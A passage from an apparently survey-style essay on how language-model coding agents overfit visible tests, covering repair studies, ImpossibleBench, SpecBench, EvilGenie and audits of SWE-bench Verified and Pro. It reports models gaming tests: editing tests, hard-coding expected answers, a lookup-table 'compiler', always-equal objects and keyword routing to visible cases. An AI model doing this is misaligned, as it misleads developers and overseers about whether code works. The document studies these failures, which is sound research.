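The overall rates rose only slightly because refinement added few patches, but most of those patches were wrong. With Claude, 14 of the 22 new passing patches failed the hidden tests (another table in the paper gives 15), and with GPT-4o, 13 of 22 failed. Refinement may not have caused all of these failures, since it ran only on tasks where the first patch had failed the test, and those were probably harder.

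One refined patch was for a bug in the astronomy library astropy, which changed some quotation marks when it processed an empty string. The patch called a text-replacement function three times in a row, and it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones. Other patches passed by accessing private parts of the program, which Ahmed and colleagues consider a security risk.

Repair against visible tests still helped slightly on average. Ahmed and colleagues count seven refined Claude patches that passed the hidden tests. One of the seven replaced a patch that was already correct, and refinement broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was four tasks out of 449.

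The visible tests were often wrong too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, e-Otter++ writes a valid test, one that fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, for 63% of these tasks. The other 166 or so tests were wrong or useless. A patch can therefore fail the hidden tests because it overfits a good test or because it satisfies a bad one, and the published rates combine the two. The refinement loop relied on the tests more than their quality justified. In 18 of its 22 successes with Claude it changed only the code, and in three it changed only the test.

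### Hiding the test and revealing a better one

Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by giving the model less information about the failure. One version of the loop withheld the test but still gave the model extra details, such as the faulty line. Another withheld both and indicated only that a test was still failing.

| What the model received | Claude: newly passing patches | Failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: newly passing patches | Failed hidden tests |
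|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and details | 22 | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| Details only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Neither | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Fewer patches passed, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests stayed between 57% and 72%. With so few patches, the differences could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that a model can overfit to a test without reading it. The loop repeats until a patch passes the test, so the test result determines which patch is kept even when the model can't see the test. Wu and colleagues make the same point about evaluation, arguing that a test no longer counts as unseen evidence once its result has influenced a patch.

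In another run, the researchers replaced the generated tests with the developers' own reproduction tests, which check the reported bug. The regression tests, which check behaviour that already worked, stayed hidden. Among patches that passed the reproduction tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) failed the regression tests. Better tests probably explain part of the improvement. But the hidden tests were also easier to pass in this run, because they no longer included the reproduction tests, which were now used to guide the repair.

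GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would overfit. The rates may also be too low for the models tested, because Ahmed and colleagues did not check whether either model had seen the developers' fixes during training.

### Sampling until something passes

A simpler way to use a visible test is to keep sampling new programs until one passes. Stroebl and colleagues showed that the accuracy of this method has a ceiling, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how quickly it gets there. Let a be the chance that one attempt is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the system makes N attempts at a task and submits a random one of those that passed, it submits a correct program with probability

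(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Suppose 20% of the programs a model writes are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass the visible tests, so a is 0.2 and s is 0.3. The model's success rate is 20% with one attempt, 44% with three and 65% with ten. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the rate cannot exceed a/s, which is 67%.

Stronger models can look better or worse on overfitting, depending on the measure. Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of stronger models' passing programs are wrong, while Iyengar found that a larger share of their wrong programs pass. Suppose a weak model writes 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, and 8 of the wrong ones pass. A strong model writes 80 correct programs and 20 wrong ones, and 5 of the wrong ones pass. The tests catch 90% of the weak model's wrong programs and only 75% of the strong model's. However, 29% of the weak model's passing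 programs are wrong, compared with 6% of the strong model's.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was meant to select the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers, and the tests contained no decimals. A second failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. These look like ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, not attempts to get around the tests.

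### Newer models on larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 tasks that involve building software from scratch, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query.

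Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search strategy. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps. The largest gaps tended to be on larger programs, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

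In the most blatant case, Codex wrote a program that was meant to be a C compiler but only looked up stored answers. Codex had run the visible test programs through a real compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the lookup program had a higher visible score. Even if a model cheats only occasionally, a search that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to pick one that cheats.

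Such exploits were rare. More often, a program handled each feature on its own but failed when a task needed several at once. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong, since a program can fail a combined test because the combination is hard. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026) adds a useful control by scoring a good reference design on the same visible and hidden cases. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded the reference designs' gap by 0.107 on the reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of that excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

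Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. This cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, raised it by 25 points on the C compiler, and changed it little on several other tasks. More informative tests seem to help when the model can write a correct program but the original tests did not require one.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found case-specific code in another setting, where models build or improve other AI agents. In 14 of 25 optimisation runs, the model fitted its agent to the visible cases. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to recognise the visible kinds of task and sent each to its own set of instructions. This raised the score by 59.4 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Both this study and *SpecBench* show that newer models still overfit to visible tests, but neither covers fixing bugs in existing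 projects, so they don't update the repair rates from 2025.

### Tests that contradict the task

When a model's code fails a hidden test, it is hard to tell whether the model misunderstood the task or worked around the visible tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of this ambiguity by making the visible tests wrong on purpose. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, but a visible test expects 6 for (2, 5). A correct function returns 5 and fails the test, so any function that passes must violate the task.

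The researchers built tasks whose tests conflict with the written instructions, using 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has a "one-off" version, which changes one expected result, and a "conflicting" version, which adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. They told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. A model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes anyway.

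GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that taking a shortcut in a large project still requires some understanding of the code.

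The models used four general methods:

- changing the tests;
- recognising the tested input and returning the expected answer;
- returning an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with;
- keeping track of earlier calls, so that the same input can give different results.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Anyone who reads the patch can at least see an edited test. The other three methods leave the tests unchanged and put the deceptive code in the program itself.

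These rates do not estimate how often models cheat in normal work, where most tests agree with the task. Some of the passes can also be interpreted more charitably. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *EvilGenie* that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even if the instructions forbid it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting and justified this as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

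### Instructions and access that changed the rates

The prompt's wording had a large effect on the competition problems and a modest one on SWE-bench. The loosest prompt told the model to implement the function and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if a test contradicted the description and not to shape the code around the tests. Both prompts forbade changing the tests.

| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
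|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

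The option to stop, which let a model end the task by flagging the bad test, is probably the most practical of these changes. Without it, even a model that had correctly reported the problem was told again that its code had failed and had to keep submitting. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the two OpenAI models, and it slightly reduced performance on the ordinary tasks.

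Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented the models from changing them and preserved ordinary performance. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests, but it can't stop a model from writing special cases into the program. Hiding the test had helped much less in the repair experiment, but the two studies measure different things. A model is unlikely to guess an absurd expected value it can't see, but a wrong patch can easily pass an incomplete test even when the model isn't trying to cheat.

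### How often models special-case ordinary problems

Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and editable test files. They hid up to ten tests per problem and also used language models and human reviewers to look for cheating. The tests were fair for 145 problems. Claude Code with Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers on three of these, Codex with GPT-5 on one, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none.

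The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several valid answers. On these, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast fits the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that models special-case far more often when an honest solution can't pass.

Claude Code also wrote what the researchers call heuristic solutions for 30 of the 145 fair problems. Such a program might solve small inputs properly but always return 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Three of these programs passed both the visible and hidden tests. The hidden tests also flagged two genuine solutions that were just too slow. Language models acting as judges did better than the hidden tests here. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, the judges missed between a third and more than half of the cheating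 on SWE-bench tasks, which involve much more code.

Developers report their own rates in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers coding tasks chosen because models are likely to cheat on them. Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests in 5% of cases, and an automated classifier flagged 14%. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. Gabor and colleagues complain that the card leaves the denominator of these percentages unclear. In their own data, six of Sonnet 4's 145 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. That is about 4% of all its programs, but nearly 9% of those that passed the visible tests.

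They also cite METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%) on longer and more complex tasks. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no significant trend in cheating over time across all the models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of these problems without cheating, so the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

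### How training can reward special-casing

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning on test results. The model writes many solutions to a task, the tests score them, and training makes the high-scoring solutions more likely. If the score depends only on the tests, a solution that special-cases the test inputs scores as high as a correct one.

The effect could be worst on tasks that the model can't yet solve. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, and the only two that pass have the expected answers written into them. Training then rewards those two and none of the 98 honest failures. GenProg started every search afresh, so a bad patch for one bug didn't affect the next, but a trained model may carry the habit of hardcoding answers over to other tasks, including ones where nobody is checking for it.

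Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite *Countdown-Code* for the finding that about 1% cheating in the examples a model first learns from can lead to severe cheating during later reinforcement learning. The choice of training examples therefore matters too. Developers often build sets of examples by sampling solutions and keeping those that pass the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that weak tests will let wrong solutions in.

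## Audits of the benchmarks that score language-model repair

Weak tests also distort the benchmarks that developers use to compare coding models. A test that accepts a wrong patch raises a model's score, and a test that rejects a correct one lowers it. Researchers have audited SWE-bench and its successors for both errors, though most audits check for only one.

### How SWE-bench gives a verdict

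The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a GitHub issue that the project's developers have since fixed. Scoring a patch takes four steps.

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests that will judge the result.
3. The test harness runs two groups of hidden tests on the edited code. Reproduction tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Regression tests pass both before and after that fix.
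4. If the patch passes every test in both groups, the task counts as resolved.

A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. Most of the reproduction tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so developers wrote them to confirm a fix they had already chosen, not to catch every wrong patch or allow for every correct one.

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. According to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. That set became the main leaderboard, and Martinez and Franch's *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) counted 133 entries on it by September 2025, 74 of them from industry. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from 2025, has 731 public tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

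### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' fix

EvalPlus (2023) had already exposed weak tests in benchmarks of short functions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave HumanEval and MBPP 80 times more tests. Adding tests is fairly easy for short functions, because their inputs are simple and a reference solution supplies the right outputs. It can be harder in a large project, where tests may not easily reach the changed code and the reference patch may do things that the issue doesn't require.

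PatchDiff, by Wang, Pradel and Liu, uses differential testing to compare patches that SWE-bench accepted with the reference patches. Wu and colleagues note that the people who then inspect the differences may label a patch uncertain.

Of the 877 accepted patches in the study, 68 (8%) failed when the researchers ran the project's wider test suite, which SWE-bench runs only in part. PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 (30%). The researchers inspected 77 patches with differences and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51.

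If those 77 patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are clearly incorrect. The total rises to about 246 if every undecided patch is also wrong. So between 8% and 28% of all 877 are incorrect. The range is wide because issues often omit the expected behavior for a particular input.

### Tests designed to break accepted patches

UTBoost (2025) used a language model to add tests to SWE-bench and exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. It also corrected faults in the log parser, the part of the harness that reads test output to determine which tests passed. A parser fault can record a failed test as passed even when the tests are good, much as the faulty PHP harness did for GenProg, so such a fault is not evidence that the tests are weak.

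Yu and colleagues measured the effect of UTBoost's added tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard. The tests rejected only 105 patches, on 10 of the 500 tasks. The group's own system, SWE-ABS, searches for weaknesses more aggressively.

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then rewrites any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
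2. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the patch or depend on it. The model adds tests for any of these lines that the suite doesn't reach.
3. The model writes patches that are deliberately wrong but pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each one really differs in behaviour from the reference patch.
4. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, the model adds a test that rejects it. If a patch that is equivalent to the reference fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

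One task concerns a file format in which "NO", in any capitalisation, marks a missing value. The model wrote a patch that recognised only "NO" and "no". The patch passed because the original tests used only those two spellings. A test with "No" would have caught the error.

SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, less than 19.8 because they are calculated over all 15,000 attempts (30 entries on 500 tasks) and not just the accepted patches. METR's maintainers rejected a larger share of passing patches, but partly for poor code quality.

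The first batch of new tests rejected accepted patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unreached lines raised the count to only 198, and adding the step with wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can easily run a faulty line without checking the value it produces.

### An accepted patch that writes invalid Python

Sphinx, a documentation generator, sometimes has to turn parsed Python code back into text. In Python, `A[1, 2]` means that A is indexed by the tuple `(1, 2)`, so Sphinx has to leave out the tuple's parentheses when it writes the index. One agent, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote a patch that leaves out the parentheses for every tuple, which turns the empty tuple `()` into an empty string.

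| Code to reproduce | Reference patch | Agent's patch | Covered by the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A[1, 2]` | `A[1, 2]` | `A[1, 2]` | yes |
| `A[()]` | `A[()]` | `A[]` | no |

Python doesn't accept `A[]`, so the patch is wrong under any reading of the issue. The reference patch checks that the tuple has elements before dropping the parentheses, and SWE-ABS added a test for an empty tuple.

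Other rejections are more debatable. One task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. The password goes into an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 accepted patches don't. They work for every password in the original tests but fail when SWE-ABS supplies an integer. They are wrong only if a Django project is allowed to set its password as an integer, and Yu and colleagues cite nothing in the issue that settles this.

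Two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. They suggest that agents write shallow solutions that satisfy the explicit tests. However, the agents had never seen these tests, so any such tendency would have to come from their training or from tests they wrote themselves, and the researchers examined neither.

### How much the rankings moved

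The top entry, an agent called TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 entries changed rank, but only 8.4 points had separated the first from the thirtieth, so small changes in score could alter the ranking. UTBoost's tests had changed the rank of 24 entries while lowering scores by just 0.7 points on average. The correlation between the old and new rankings, which would be 1 if no rank had changed, is more informative. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with those of SWE-ABS.

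SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests were no better. The best agent resolved 46% of Pro, compared with 79% of Verified. Yu and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS on 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had resolved. The new tests lowered scores on this sample by 16.5 points on average, similar to the drop on Verified.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. In pytest, a testing tool, one display option crashed when a test's parameter was raw bytes. The developers fixed this with a function that converts the value safely, and they limited its output to 42 characters instead of the default 240. No limit appears in the issue, but SWE-ABS generated a test that required at most 42 characters, so a patch that kept the default would have failed.

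This is an overspecified test, meaning that it requires a detail the task description never stated. SWE-ABS has two steps meant to remove such tests, but when the researchers read the new tests for all 500 tasks, they still found 53 tasks where some were tied to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results. Without the 53 tasks, SWE-ABS still rejects 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or 15%, so these tasks account for only part of the result.

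Yu and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, or 53 of 500 tasks. Because this is a share of tasks, it doesn't show how many correct patches the uncorrected tests would have rejected.

The benchmarks' original tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve reliably in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes the same figure as covering faults in either the tests or the problem descriptions, so some of these tasks may have vague descriptions instead.

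The 59.4% can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are the most likely to have unfair tests. It amounts to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are affected. The audit didn't cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Its July report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The estimate combines two results that *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports separately. An automated pipeline judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some required a class to have the exact name the developers had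 chosen.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

Finding overspecified tests is harder than finding weak ones. One wrong patch that passes proves a test is weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong, so a failure alone doesn't show that a test is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu first asked language models to find overspecified tests, then loosened those tests to see which failed patches would pass.

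In the first stage, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's description and its reproduction tests. Each model scored the task on whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, from 1 (the description states what the tests check) to 4 (the tests check how the developers wrote their fix). A task counted as overspecified if both models gave it at least 3. On tasks that earlier evidence had settled, the two models together flagged 100 of 112 overspecified tasks and 4 of 94 fair ones. These were clear cases, so the models may do worse on borderline ones.

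The models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%), even though engineers had screened those tasks for this fault. In one example, a Django date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. To resolve the issue as written, a patch only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that stops the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, fails the test.

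The models also flagged 258 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%). That is slightly more than OpenAI's reviewers considered broken for any reason, which suggests that the two audits used different standards. The models rated 143 of the 258 as only mildly overspecified. They may also flag more fair tasks on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. Aggarwal and Hu could not check this because they had no SWE-bench Pro tasks that they knew to be fair.

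The top 30 entries on Verified resolved 88% of the unflagged tasks on average but 31% of the flagged ones. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points even among tasks that engineers had rated equally difficult.

In the second stage, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the requirements that the descriptions had left open. The researchers kept a loosened suite only if it met three conditions:

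- at least one reproduction test still fails on the old code;
- the reference patch passes every test;
- the patches that passed the original tests still pass.

They then used the loosened tests to grade 2,186 patches that had failed only the reproduction tests, on 108 of the flagged tasks. Of these patches, 1,331 (61%) passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so as a control the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed, 120 (29%) then passed, 96 of them on five tasks. For four of those five tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests were probably accepting wrong patches.

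The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests reject many correct patches, but it doesn't prove that all 1,331 are correct. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two that had flagged them, so when it was allowed to decline and declined all 79 control tasks, it was partly repeating its earlier judgement.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how both errors can affect the same patch. The issue asks pylint to stop storing its data in a folder directly under the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`, but the test requires the user's cache directory. None of the top 30 entries passed this test. All 30 passed the loosened test, including one that used the location named in the issue. But the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

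### One agent's score under both corrections

The two audits used many of the same leaderboard entries, so their effects on individual agents can be compared. The table shows four agents' published scores on Verified, their scores with the stronger tests from SWE-ABS, and their scores if every patch that passed a loosened test counted as correct. The last column applies both changes.

| Agent | Published | Stronger tests | Loosened tests | Both |
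|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 81.8% | 71.2% |

TRAE's score ranges from 62% to 88% depending on which error the graders correct. That range is three times the gap between first and thirtieth place on the published leaderboard. Correcting both errors eliminates TRAE's seven-point lead over OpenHands.

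The last column is a rough calculation, because nobody has run the SWE-ABS tests on the patches that passed only after loosening, and some of those patches would probably fail. Some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected may be correct, such as those that differ from the reference only on integer passwords.

### Leaked answers

A benchmark score can be misleading even if every verdict is right. A model that saw the developers' fix during training may reproduce it from memory. That patch is correct, so stronger tests would accept it too, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug. Wu and colleagues therefore treat contamination, a model's earlier exposure to a benchmark's material, as a separate problem from test-suite overfitting.

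OpenAI's other reason for abandoning Verified was contamination. According to Blockchain News, the February analysis found signs that the training data of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had included solutions to the benchmark's tasks. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI said such gains were increasingly due to exposure to the benchmark during training.

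OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July, five months after making it. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026). Those models looked up the answers while working on the tasks, so removing the later commits from the task files should prevent this leak, which is much easier than removing what a model learned in training.

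Overspecified tests might help to detect memorisation. If a test requires a detail that neither the issue nor the code suggests, a model that supplies it has either guessed or memorised it. Aggarwal and Hu propose prompting models for such details with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that repeatedly produces the right details from the issue alone was probably trained on the fix.

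### Can models write tests that judge patches?

Coding agents also write their own tests to decide whether a patch is finished. Ahmed and colleagues applied the usual standard for such tests, which uses only the old code and the reference patch. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how well such tests evaluate other patches.

They chose 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. They excluded tasks where a language-model audit found the official tests weak or overspecified, along with tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce. For each task they collected patches written by many agents, for a total of 82,579 patches. They labelled patches correct if they passed the benchmark's own tests (27,749) and incorrect if they failed (54,830). Twelve agents then wrote test suites for the tasks. The table shows results for four of these agents.

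| Model | Suite fails on old code, passes on reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The first and last columns are percentages of tasks, and the middle two are averages of each task's percentage of patches. GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right on the most tasks, but it did so with strict tests that rejected half of the correct patches. An agent that relied on such tests would often keep rewriting code that already worked. The differences between the top three models in the last column are not statistically significant.

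The last column is a very strict measure, because the average task has 133 sampled patches and a single wrong verdict fails the whole task. A suite that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 133 right on only about 7% of tasks. The middle columns are therefore a better guide to how useful the suites are. The suites are clearly worse at accepting correct patches than at rejecting incorrect ones.

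Some of the disagreements may come from flaws in the benchmark, since its own tests supplied the labels. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration listed several default network addresses. The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses or an empty list. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite didn't check the order, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

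Lu and colleagues also used these measures to choose training examples for a smaller model, which then resolved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified instead of 67.5%. Much of that gain probably came from the extra training data. With the same amount of data, choosing examples by how well their tests judged many patches gave 70.2%, compared with 69.5% for choosing them by the reference patch alone.
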